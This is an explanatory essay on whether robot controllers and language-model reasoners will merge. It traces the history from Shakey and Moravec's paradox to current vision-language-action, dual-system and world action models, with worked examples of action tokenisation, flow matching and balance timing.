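# Robot controllers and language-model reasoners: whether they will merge, and what a body would add to reasoning

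## What are robot controllers and reasoning programs, and why were they built separately?

A robot controller is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. A reasoning program, or reasoner, works out answers and plans in words, logic or code. The usual reasoner today is a large language model, a neural network trained on text, though many now accept images too. Engineers built early versions of both in the 1950s, but the two lines of work had little to do with each other for most of the time since. In the 2020s laboratories began joining them so that robots could carry out requests made in ordinary language. This work raises the questions of whether controllers and reasoners will become one program, and whether practice with a body, physical or simulated, makes a reasoner better at reasoning in general.

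### One kitchen task from both sides

Suppose a robot has to make beef Stroganoff, the example that Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, used to explain what future machines would need. (Hans Moravec is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and much of the early argument about merging the two kinds of program is his.)

A reasoner represents the dish as a series of conditional steps. The steps are to slice the beef, brown it and add the sour cream, or to look for yoghurt if there is no sour cream. Its inputs are statements, such as "the knife is on the countertop". Its answer is equally good whether it takes a second or a minute.

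The controller's job is to slice the beef, and almost nothing in the recipe helps with that. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's position, and a camera tracks the knife and the meat. The controller uses these readings to compute the next small movement and sends it to the motors. Then it reads the sensors again, because the meat has slid a little. In the simplest controllers, the command is proportional to the error. For example, if the wrist should be at 40 degrees and the sensor reads 37, the controller sends the motor a command proportional to the 3-degree difference, then repeats the calculation with a new reading a few milliseconds later. Newer robots often replace this formula with a trained neural network, which roboticists call a policy, but the cycle of sensing, computing and commanding is the same. Because the knife keeps moving, a late command can be as bad as a wrong one.

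### Shakey and the painted blocks

By 1965, Moravec recalled, reasoning programs were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. Around 1970, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and mechanical arms to the computers running these programs, expecting the programs to collect their own information. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Wheeled robots were also slow. According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the Stanford Cart, which used stereoscopic vision to steer around obstacles, needed five hours to cover 30 metres in 1980.

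The best-known early attempt to put both kinds of program in one machine was Shakey, a wheeled robot that the research institute SRI developed in California from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, describes a system of five levels. The lowest was the vehicle itself, linked by radio to a computer far too big for it to carry. The second level consisted of simple actions such as ROLL and TILT, and the third of packaged routines such as PUSH and GO TO, which had their own error correction. The fourth was a planner, STRIPS, which had a description of when the robot could use each routine and what the routine would change. It used these descriptions to assemble a sequence of routines that led to the goal. The top level, PLANEX, carried out the plan. According to *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a set of Williams College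 lecture notes, PLANEX kept comparing the current state of the world with the preconditions of the remaining steps, so one bad push did not necessarily ruin the whole plan.

A reasoner that calls controllers by name is an old design, and it worked, but in a room that the team had prepared for it. The blocks were plain boxes and wedges painted a uniform red, grey or white. The lighting removed almost all shadows, the floor tiles had no visible markings, and a dark moulding showed the camera where the walls met the floor. From the outset, the team treated articulated limbs and delicate grasping as irrelevant to their purpose. They also planned no extensive research on vision, although they ranked it among the most important problems in the field, and by the end they described their first step towards general vision as "very small indeed". Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), who worked on the planner,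 observed that people commonly think such tasks need little skill or intelligence, but that the tasks pose important conceptual problems.

### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between the freshman-level theorem provers and the arms that fumbled with blocks is now called Moravec's paradox, though Rodney Brooks of MIT, Marvin Minsky and others also pointed it out in the 1980s. Moravec wrote in 1991 that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". His university had just built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a person had to type in the moves. The best robot available for moving ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable.

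His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly. They fail to notice how badly because until recently nothing else could do it at all. He liked to illustrate this with arithmetic. William Shanks spent years computing π by hand to 707 digits, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989, a computer computed more than a billion digits during a test.

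Moravec also tried to put a number on the gap, starting from the retina, whose circuitry biologists understand fairly well. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, an article he wrote in 2008, sets out the sum. The retina checks about a million image regions for edges and motion, some ten times a second each. Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for one such check. Hence

1,000,000 regions × 10 checks per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second,

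or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing layer, which in round numbers gives 100 million MIPS. Robotics researchers of the 1970s and 1980s had computers of about 1 MIPS. A machine like that can search for a proof, but it falls short of a single retina by a factor of a thousand.

The step from retina to brain is the weak one, and Moravec himself called it risky. His totals varied with the method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled getting one trillion operations per second from counting switching events, ten trillion from counting neurons, and 100 trillion from scaling by volume. His doctoral adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theory. Neither man seems to have been entirely right. Moravec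 was correct that the computers of the 1970s were far too weak for vision. But processors on sale today exceed 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second (not the same unit as his instructions), and robots still cannot do everything that people do with their hands. Training methods and training data also mattered a great deal.

These figures largely explain why the two kinds of program were developed separately. Logic researchers could get results from the computers they had, and had some reason to think that the right program would eventually cover every human skill. Vision researchers needed hours to analyse one image. The techniques also had little in common. A theorem prover works on a small number of clean statements, whereas the successful vision and arm programs applied statistics, vector algebra and geometry to masses of unreliable measurements.

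How much of the paradox remains is disputed. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats perception as the obstacle that held autonomous machines back for decades until machine learning removed it, leaving open how to connect perception to planning and action. That seems to overstate the progress in perception. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) tested models on ARC-style puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule behind a set of coloured grids, and separated the task into a stage that only reads the image and a stage that only reasons. With the models of that time, fixing the reading alone brought large gains, and better reasoning mattered less. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, gives a more recent example. Shown a picture of a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that the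 robot would need power and a program to turn the wheels. The expected answer was that somebody has to flip it over. The example illustrates this kind of error, but the researchers picked it out for display, so it doesn't indicate how common such errors are.

For robot controllers, part of the difficulty has shifted from carrying out a movement to choosing the right one. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested robot policies on tasks that required them to grasp an object by a particular part. The success rate roughly doubled when any grip was accepted. This means the policies could often grasp the object, and much of their failure came from choosing the wrong place to grip it. A controller with that weakness is an obvious candidate for help from a reasoner.

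### Brooks's robots without a central reasoner

In the mid-1980s Brooks concluded from these failures that robots should perhaps do without an internal model of the room, since they kept getting stuck while building one and reasoning about it. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) argued against dividing a robot into units that pass each other descriptions of the world. He divided it instead into activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. One keeps the robot from hitting things, another drives it towards a goal, and no central program uses a map to choose between them. Robots built this way ran unsupervised in ordinary offices, which Shakey could not do. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) named situatedness and embodiment as two cornerstones of the approach. A situated system responds to its actual surroundings at that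 moment rather than working from an abstract description. An embodied system has a body, physical or simulated, through which it senses and acts.

In the encyclopedia article *robotics*, Moravec (2003) granted that many insects seem to work like this, and he described the Roomba vacuum cleaner, from a company that Brooks co-founded, as a useful product of the idea. But he objected that a momentary sensor error produces erratic behaviour, which is tolerable in a small robot and dangerous in a large one. He also objected that the design offers no direct way to specify long sequences of actions, which are what people want robots for. The Stroganoff recipe is such a sequence, and it is hard to see how avoiding obstacles and seeking goals could ever combine to produce it.

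*Intelligence without Robots*, another critic's reply to Brooks, accepted his aim of studying complete agents in real environments but argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are much cheaper. Much current work on language-model agents takes place in such software.

### Four generations and a melding

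Moravec's plan was to start with machines that could perceive and move, and to add reasoning last. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (December 2000), one of several versions of the plan, describes four generations of "universal robots", each with the computing power of a more capable animal than the last.

The first generation would run application programs for almost any simple chore, but would handle only the situations its programmers had written in. A robot that banged its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef would keep doing so until the manufacturer sent a fix. In the second generation, programs would offer alternatives at every step, such as using the left or right hand, and separate "conditioning modules" would send a positive signal when a job was done quickly and a negative one after a collision. Alternatives that led to collisions would gradually drop out of use, though this process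 is slow and some dishes get broken along the way.

The third generation would avoid this problem by rehearsing in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies and objects would move. The robot could cook the Stroganoff there many times before touching a pan, and a simulated collision would adjust its habits exactly as a real one does. Moravec wanted the simulator to include much more than physics. It would also contain the names, values and proper places of things, and the goals and preferences of the people in the house, so that the robot could answer questions about why it had done something. He expected that building it would take thousands of programmers, along with robots gathering experience.

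The fourth would be able to abstract and generalize, and it would come from "melding powerful reasoning programs to third-generation machines".

| Generation | Computing power (2000 version) | Animal comparison | What it adds | Dates given in 1991 | Dates given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 MIPS | lizard | fixed programs for many chores | 2000–2010 | about 2020 |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | mouse | learning from reward and penalty | 2010–2020 | about 2030 |
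| Third | 5 million MIPS | monkey | rehearsal in a simulator | 2020–2030 | by 2040 |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | human | abstract reasoning | 2030–2040 | before 2050 |

The forecast's dates slipped by a decade or more in twelve years, but the predicted order, with capable robots coming before programs with broad common sense, was more important and has held up worse. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, compared conscious reasoning to ripples on a deep pool of perception and skill. He expected robots to build up that depth steadily. He asked of reasoning programs, "can pools be filled surface down?", and predicted that they would continue to lack broad common sense, even of a purely verbal kind, in the coming decades. Language models instead acquired a great deal of verbal common sense from text, without a robot body, while general household robots were still in development.

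### Why the simulator was supposed to supply meaning

Moravec put the simulator between the robot and the reasoner because a reasoning program's symbols, he wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, mean nothing until a person interprets them. A medical diagnosis program, for example, needs a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. In his earlier essay, he wrote that such a program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it contains no model of bicycles, people or diseases.

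The missing link is usually called grounding, meaning whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing it is about. In Moravec's design, the simulator provides this connection in both directions. Sensor readings keep the simulated kitchen in line with the real one, so the reasoner can get facts from the simulation that it could never have extracted from raw camera data, such as that the knife is on the countertop. The reasoner's instruction to put the knife in the drawer becomes a simulated movement, which the robot can try out and correct before its arm moves.

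He also expected the simulator to improve the reasoning itself. His precedent was a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote at IBM in 1959 to prove theorems in geometry. Before trying to prove that two sides of a figure were equal, for example, the program calculated their lengths in a particular diagram with numerical coordinates. If the lengths differed, the general statement was false and the program could drop it. This saved a great deal of fruitless search, and by Moravec's account the program went on to prove most of the theorems in Euclid's *Elements*. A robot could use its simulator to test its ideas about kitchens in the same way.

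Part of this argument is out of date. Moravec imagined that the reasoner would descend from theorem provers and expert systems, which need clean statements that somebody has prepared. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text, can locate the knife from an image of the countertop, so it does not need a simulator for that. The arguments for using a simulator to rehearse actions and check ideas against examples still hold. Philosophers still disagree about whether a simulator gives words their meaning or only adds more symbols that need interpreting.

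*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that grounding and embodiment should be treated separately. In response to Moravec's paradox, it argues that a system can be intelligent without any knowledge of the physical world, and that a system could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body. The paper concedes that a body makes this intuition much easier to learn, which leaves a large practical role for robots.

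### Four things "merge" can mean

People use "melding" and "merging" for at least four arrangements, which differ in what happens to the two programs.

- In tool-calling, a reasoner sends requests to a controller, such as "slice the beef", and waits for the result. STRIPS and Shakey's PUSH routine stood in this relation. Either program can be replaced without retraining the other.
- In joint training, there are still two networks, but engineers train them to work together. The reasoner can then pass the controller a set of numbers that carries more detail than a sentence would.
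- A single network does both jobs: it takes in the recipe and the view of the chopping board, and it puts out the movements of the arm.
- In data exchange, the two programs stay separate at work, but each learns from material that the other produced. A language model might train on records of simulated robots dropping things, and a controller might train on recordings that a language model has labelled.

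Moravec's fourth generation comes closest to tool-calling, with the simulator as an additional tool for the reasoner to consult.

The difference matters most for the question of whether a body improves reasoning, which is a question about transfer, a gain on one kind of task caused by training on another. Plain tool-calling cannot produce transfer because it doesn't change the reasoner's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If a robot cooks well by calling a controller, that is good evidence that the combination is useful, but no evidence that the reasoner has learned anything from having a body. Testing for transfer requires training a reasoner on movement, then comparing it with a copy that never had that training on a problem that involves no movement.

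## How do today's robots join reasoning to movement?

Robot developers now use five main designs to turn a request in ordinary language into motor commands. The designs differ mostly in whether the language component passes the movement component a string of integers, a sentence, an internal vector or a predicted video. Most of the controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements.

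This section uses one request to compare the designs. In July 2026 Google DeepMind asked Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reported that Apollo walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in its place. For the other designs, the request is only an illustration. Nearly all the test results below come from the organisations that built the systems.

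### Movements written as tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used the same mechanism to move a robot. It started from vision-language models that could already answer questions about images, and trained them to also answer what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction. The answer is a string of integers: one marks whether the task is finished, three give the hand's change of position, three give its rotation, and one gives the opening of the gripper.

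Each distance or angle therefore has to become one of 256 integers. Suppose the permitted range runs from −1 to 1 and the hand should move by 0.30. Then

width of one bin = 2 / 256 ≈ 0.0078

bin number = (0.30 + 1) / 0.0078125 = 166.4, which rounds down to 166, counting from 0.

If the range represents 5 cm in either direction, 0.30 means 1.5 cm, and each of the 256 bins covers about 0.4 mm. That is precise enough for handling a watering can, but it might not be for threading a needle.

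The network also needs tokens to stand for these integers. One of the two base models already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000. The other did not, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the integers.

On the watering-can errand, the network receives the camera image and the question. It writes eight integers, the second of which, 166, means "1.5 cm along the first axis". A small program converts the integers back into distances, and the arm moves. The camera then takes another picture and the process repeats. While the robot is working, the software allows the network to choose only action tokens, so it cannot reply with a sentence.

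RT-2 merges reasoning and movement in a single network, so knowledge from the web can affect what the arm does. In about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 could place objects on particular numbers or icons that had never been targets in the robot data. When it first wrote out a short chain of thought, it could pick a rock as an improvised hammer. But its physical skills did not extend beyond the demonstrations, which the team had collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. RT-2 might well identify a watering can but fail to lift it if the demonstrations contained no similar grip.

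It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters (weights), issued one to three commands a second, and a version with 5 billion issued about five. This was partly because it wrote each command one token at a time. At eight tokens per command, 50 commands a second would require 400 tokens a second. Later designs that keep tokens compress them. According to *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a method called FAST compresses whole sequences of actions so the network writes fewer tokens.

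### A separate action network, trained by flow matching

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, kept the vision-language model but added separate weights for movement. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) combines PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, with an "action expert" of 300 million parameters. The action expert can use the larger model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers in its computation. The action expert outputs movements as ordinary decimal numbers, so it doesn't need to divide them into bins.

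It also outputs many commands at once. An action chunk is a short sequence of future movements that a network predicts together and the robot carries out in order. π0 predicts 50 actions per chunk, which is one second of movement at its top rate of 50 commands a second (50 hertz, or Hz). The large network therefore doesn't have to run again for every command, and because the action expert works out all 50 actions together, they can form one smooth motion. But the later commands in a chunk are based on an old image. If somebody moves the watering can after 0.2 seconds, the arm keeps heading for the old position until a new chunk replaces the current one.

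The action expert generates its chunks by flow matching, a method also used in many image and video generators. Human demonstrations are often hard to copy because several movements may be equally good, and flow matching deals with this difficulty. For example, a robot can approach the can's handle from the left or the right. Suppose −0.5 stands for the left approach, 0.5 for the right, and people demonstrated each equally often. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will output 0, which sends the hand straight into the can.

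Flow matching starts instead from random noise and turns it into an action gradually. For training, engineers take an action from a demonstration, draw random noise of the same size, and mix the two:

x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · action

Here t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated action. In between, x_t moves along a straight line with the velocity

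dx_t/dt = action − noise.

The network receives x_t and t along with the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and it learns to predict this velocity. (Black and colleagues print the target as noise minus action. That sign does not fit their own rule for generating actions, which would then lead away from the action.)

To produce a new action, the robot's software starts with random noise and uses the network to correct it in ten steps of 0.1. For example, suppose the action is a single number, the only good value is 0.30, and the noise is −0.90. The velocity is 0.30 − (−0.90) = 1.20, so each step adds 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.12. The value reaches −0.30 after five steps and 0.30 after ten. In practice, the network does this for every joint and all 50 time steps at once.

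In the example with two approaches, the hand now avoids the middle. At t = 0 the noise is equally likely to lie on a line to either approach, so the best prediction of the velocity points towards their average, 0. As t grows, a negative x_t becomes more likely to lie on a line that ends at −0.5, and the predicted velocity turns towards −0.5. The process ends at one approach or the other, depending on the noise it began with.

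For the errand, π0 processes the two or three camera images and the instruction once and stores the result. Only the small action expert runs ten times, which reduces computation. The output is one second of joint movements that reach for the can.

The company has enlarged both parts since then. *π*0.6* (2025) describes the π0.6 model, which joins a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to an action expert of 860 million parameters and outputs joint angles and gripper commands at 50 Hz. The model also writes short texts for its own use that name the next sub-task, such as "pick up the watering can", but less often than it generates actions. During training, a block stops the action expert's corrections from reaching the language model, which still learns to predict movements in token form. The block is there because of how movement training affects a language model's other abilities.

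The π models are an example of joint training, as defined earlier, and the two parts are closely joined because both sets of weights work inside one model. The series has reached π0.7, which the bibliography of *IronMind* (2026) lists as a "steerable generalist" model. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers as a service. Customers upload recordings of their own robot, and the company adapts a model to it (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

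Turning noise into actions takes time because it requires repeated passes through the action expert, so one possible improvement is a better starting point. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* proposes starting from the actions the robot has just carried out. An arm's next movement usually resembles its last one, so those actions should often be much closer to the movement needed than random numbers are.

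### A slow and a fast network linked by a vector

*Helix*, from the humanoid-robot company Figure, describes a system of the same name that separates the two jobs further. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, called System 2, runs 7 to 9 times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters, called System 1, issues commands 200 times a second. The names come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

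On the errand, System 2 takes in a camera image, the position of the robot's wrists and fingers, and the request. It condenses everything relevant into one vector, a list of numbers, and writes it to shared memory. System 1 reads the latest vector together with its own, newer camera image, and every 5 milliseconds it outputs target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. It issues roughly 25 commands from each vector, so if the can slides, it can correct the hand's movement before System 2 produces another vector. System 1 also estimates how much of the task is complete, which helps determine when the robot should stop.

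Figure trained both networks jointly on about 500 hours of movements that people had performed by remote control. Nobody specified what the numbers in the vector should mean. When System 1 produced a wrong movement, the training procedure passed the correction back through the vector into System 2, so the networks gradually developed a code that worked, but that people cannot read as they could read a sentence. During training, the engineers also gave System 2 slightly older images than System 1, to match the delay on the real robot. Otherwise System 1 would have learned to rely on a more up-to-date vector than it gets in use.

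Figure calls Helix "one neural network", meaning that a single set of weights covers all the tasks, but Helix contains two networks that differ in size and speed. Figure's data preparation is also an example of data exchange, because a separate vision-language model took clips of the recorded movements and wrote an instruction that could have led to each one. Helix then learned from those instructions.

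Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of household objects that were not in the training data, but it gives no success rate. The first Helix controlled only the upper body, so someone would have had to place the robot within reach of both the table and the shelves. Helix 02 added walking and balance. Robotic Gizmos' *Introducing Helix 02* reproduces Figure's January 2026 post, which claims that the robot does the dishes from start to finish on its own. Alex Knowledge Base's technical summary, also titled *Introducing Helix 02*, describes a third layer, System 0, which sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. It sits below System 1, which still sets joint targets 200 times a second. The summary also notes that the demonstrations came without failure rates.

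NVIDIA's GR00T line began with a similar pairing of a vision-language model and a faster action network. Its newest model, GR00T 2, works on a different principle.

### A reasoner that calls a separate controller

Google DeepMind's system for Apollo uses separate models for reasoning and control. The reasoner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is an embodied reasoning model, meaning a vision-language model tuned for physical scenes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) states that it derives from the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, accepts text, images, video and sound, and outputs only text. It therefore cannot move a motor. The controller, Gemini Robotics 2, is a VLA that turns images and instructions into motor control for the whole body.

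To move the watering can, ER 2 would observe the room and break the request into steps such as walking to the table, grasping the can, walking to the shelves and lowering the can into the bin. It would pass the first step to the VLA, which produces the leg, arm and finger movements. It would then use the camera images to check whether the step had worked, and repeat it or move on. This request may be too short to need a planner. Parada describes ER 2 as the part for longer tasks, which take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

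This is tool-calling, as in Shakey. Shakey's planner could rely on written descriptions of its routines, but ER 2 has to judge from images whether the can is within reach and when the grasp is complete, so it can be wrong about its situation in ways that Shakey, with its list of facts about painted blocks, rarely was. Accordingly, Parada presents better detection of when a task begins and ends as one of the main advances. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes the two models as specialists that operate as one system, but neither the announcement nor the ER 2 model card gives a parameter count or a control rate.

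In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) raise two objections to such modular systems. The reasoner depends on the controller already having the necessary skills, and errors can build up as work passes from one module to the next. For example, a planner that misjudges the can's position will send even a good controller to the wrong place.

Later results from NVIDIA suggest that the arrangement can nevertheless help a good deal. The company had a reasoner direct GR00T 2 by splitting each job into steps, monitoring progress and choosing what to do next. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian news report, the pair assembled a toy plane, a tractor and a toy car from scattered parts in 98, 97 and 97 attempts out of 100. GR00T 2 alone managed between 71 and 84. A plausible reason for the difference is that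 the reasoner could detect a failed step and have GR00T 2 retry it, so small errors had less chance to build up.

Besides giving instructions in words, the reasoner could mark on the camera image where to grip an object and where to put it down. With these marks, success at short moves rose from 40% to 92% on one type of robot and from 30% to 70% on another. An instruction like "the green bin in the bottom shelf" leaves the controller to find the bin, whereas a mark shows it where the bin is. The marks are also useful because choosing the wrong place to grip was a common failure in the *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* tests.

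But it takes time. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026) reports that the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions while sorting rubbish.

### Predicting the video along with the movement

NVIDIA calls GR00T 2 a world action model. A VLA learns to predict actions from images and an instruction. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) defines world action models as models that also predict what the cameras will show next. Ye and colleagues, who built an earlier NVIDIA model called DreamZero, give the clearest account of how world action models work and why somebody might prefer them.

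Ye and colleagues trace a weakness of VLAs to the underlying vision-language model, which learned from still images with text. These taught it what things are and how they relate, so a VLA can carry a drink can to a photograph of Taylor Swift if its robot data taught it to move cans. But a still image of a shoe does not show how the lace moves when somebody pulls it, so a VLA asked to untie a shoelace will fail unless its robot data contained that skill. Recordings of robots are scarce, whereas the web is full of videos that show how things move. Ye and colleagues therefore started from a video generator with 14 billion parameters and added the ability to output actions.

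The calculation splits into two factors:

P(video, actions | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | video, past)

The first factor is ordinary video prediction. Given the current view and the request, the model predicts frames in which the gripper closes on the watering can's handle and lifts it. The second is inverse dynamics, or working out which joint movements would produce the motion in those frames. DreamZero computes both in one network by flow matching, applying the same mixing formula as before to video and actions together. After the robot has carried out a chunk, the software replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with those the cameras recorded, so prediction errors don't accumulate.

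This is also a single network, but it is built on a video generator, whereas RT-2 was built on a language model. A related design, *mimic-video* (2025), uses separate video and action networks. The action network takes as input the video model's internal activations when the video prediction is only partly formed.

Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero against two VLAs, NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, after training all three on the same roughly 500 hours of recordings. On types of task that appeared in the recordings, but with new objects in new places, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the work on average, compared with 27.4% for the better VLA. On ten tasks that weren't in the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

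These results support the argument but do not test its central claim in isolation. The scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. In another test of unfamiliar tasks, on a single-arm robot, DreamZero made 49% progress but finished the task only 22.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 7.5% for the VLAs. The researchers matched the number of training steps and the amount of data per step, but this does not equalise computation between models of different sizes. DreamZero is about four times as large as the original π0, so size alone could explain part of the gap. The advantage also shrank when the models received extra training on particular tasks. DreamZero was then clearly better at packing fruit but about level with the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables.

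Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, and the arm then carried out the mistaken prediction. If the video shows the gripper closing beside the handle, the gripper closes there. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that better video models will directly produce better robots, which is plausible as long as video prediction remains the main source of failures.

Generating video is slow, and their first version took 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk that lasted 1.6 seconds. They cut this to 150 milliseconds. Some of the gain came from faster hardware and from splitting the work between two processors. They also reused intermediate results that had barely changed, and trained the model to produce clean actions while its video was still mostly noise. The model then needed one refinement step instead of sixteen, so the robot acts on a very rough prediction, with little loss of performance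 in their tests. Detailed video seems to matter much more during training than when the robot is operating.

GR00T 2 applies the idea with far more data. NVIDIA presented it on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Texas (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). GR00T 2 takes recent camera frames, the instruction and the robot's state, and generates future images and matching movements. Small modules specific to each type of robot then convert the movements into motor commands. According to Infobae, the training data included 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that people wore while working, and only 23,500 hours from remotely controlled robots.

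The human video appears to help. On 72 tasks with a physical robot, NVIDIA's score rose from 50% to 70% as the company went from using none of this video to using all of it. The Chinese article *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) calls the score a measure of progress, so it may again include partly finished tasks. The article also mentions a robot that learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it. The robot had seen only people do this job, and it succeeded 65% of the time.

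NVIDIA's most advertised figure for GR00T 2 comes from a test on 50 tasks that the robot had never practised. The model succeeded 40% of the time without any demonstration, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, which took less than three minutes of robot time. But Infobae notes that NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. This selection partly explains the 95%, and the other two figures are probably also too high for an arbitrary new task. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that the model has no sense of touch and sometimes misses small errors, such as a half-turned screw. NVIDIA said in November that it would release the weights in December 2026, which would let others test the model.

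### PhysBrain 1.5 and prediction on a language foundation

A model can predict the future without giving up a language model as its base. DeepCybo Team's *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) starts from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and extends its vocabulary so that words, movements and future images are all tokens:

V = V_language ∪ V_action ∪ V_vision

The network always predicts the next token, and the format of the request determines what kind of token it produces. When asked where the watering can's handle is, the model answers in text or coordinates. When asked to reach for the handle, it writes 32 action tokens for each wrist. These encode a chunk of 16 steps, each with ten numbers: three for position, six for rotation and one for the gripper. RT-2's older method would need a token for each of those 160 numbers, five times as many. When asked what happens next, the model writes 770 tokens.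 Two mark the beginning and end, and the rest describe a small colour image, a map of distances and an outline of the robot.

PhysBrain 1.5 is the most unified design here, because language, movement and prediction share even the last layer, which chooses the output. The model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, close to the 73.3 that the team measured for OpenAI's much more general GPT-6 Astra. The team shows only selected examples of movement and prediction, so it is still unclear whether the model could reliably move an object such as a watering can.

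PhysBrain 1.5 clarifies the disagreement with Ye and colleagues but does not refute them. Both teams think that a robot model should learn how scenes change. Ye and colleagues think it should inherit this knowledge from a video generator already trained on a large part of the web's video, whereas the DeepCybo Team adds it to a language model afterwards, using about 30,000 hours of recordings of people at work. A fair test would train models of equal size from both starting points on the same robot data and run them on the same robot.

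### Where the speed comes from

Developers' published rates are easy to misread because they measure different things. DreamZero's 7 Hz counts whole chunks of movement, but its robot receives 30 commands a second. Helix's 200 Hz is the rate of its small network alone.

| System | Parameters | How often the large network runs | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, largest version | 55 billion | 1–3 times a second | 1–3 |
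| π0 | 3 billion + 300 million | at least once a second at the top rate, since a chunk lasts one second | up to 50 |
| Helix | 7 billion + 80 million | 7–9 times a second | 200 |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | about 7 times a second | 30 |

Only RT-2 had to run its large network for every command. The later systems reach higher rates by planning a stretch of movement in advance or by leaving corrections to a much smaller network. The robot's speed therefore depends less on the model's size, and the large network can run with a delay that would be far too long for the motors.

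## What has to run on the robot, and what can run in a data centre?

An arm bolted to a bench can usually stop and wait for its next command, but a walking robot that stops getting commands falls over. Remote computers can do the work that can wait, but the robot has to carry a computer for the rest.

### How fast a body falls

A standing robot behaves roughly like a mass balanced on top of a stick. If the mass is at height l above the ground and leans by a small angle θ, gravity makes the lean grow:

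d²θ/dt² = (g / l) · θ

where g is 9.81 m/s². A body that starts at rest with a lean of θ₀ then follows

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t / τ), with τ = √(l / g).

For a mass 1 m above the ground, the time constant τ is √(1 / 9.81) ≈ 0.32 seconds. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, starts slowly and then grows almost exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds. If nothing corrects a lean of 0.1 degrees, it becomes

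after 0.5 s: 0.1 × cosh(0.5 / 0.32) ≈ 0.25 degrees

after 2 s: 0.1 × cosh(2 / 0.32) ≈ 26 degrees.

The formula is a linear approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the angle grows. Real robots can take a step to avoid falling, and four-legged ones have a wide base. But the scale is about right. A slight push from the ankles corrects a lean of a quarter of a degree, whereas a robot leaning by 26 degrees is already falling. Small robots have even less time, since a mass at 25 cm has a time constant of 0.16 seconds.

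Current language models are far too slow for this. *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), estimated that real-time control of legged robots needs about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models tested managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The body in the example would hit the floor after about 2.4 seconds, before the second command arrived. The models would have to become 200 to 400 times faster to reach the estimated rate.

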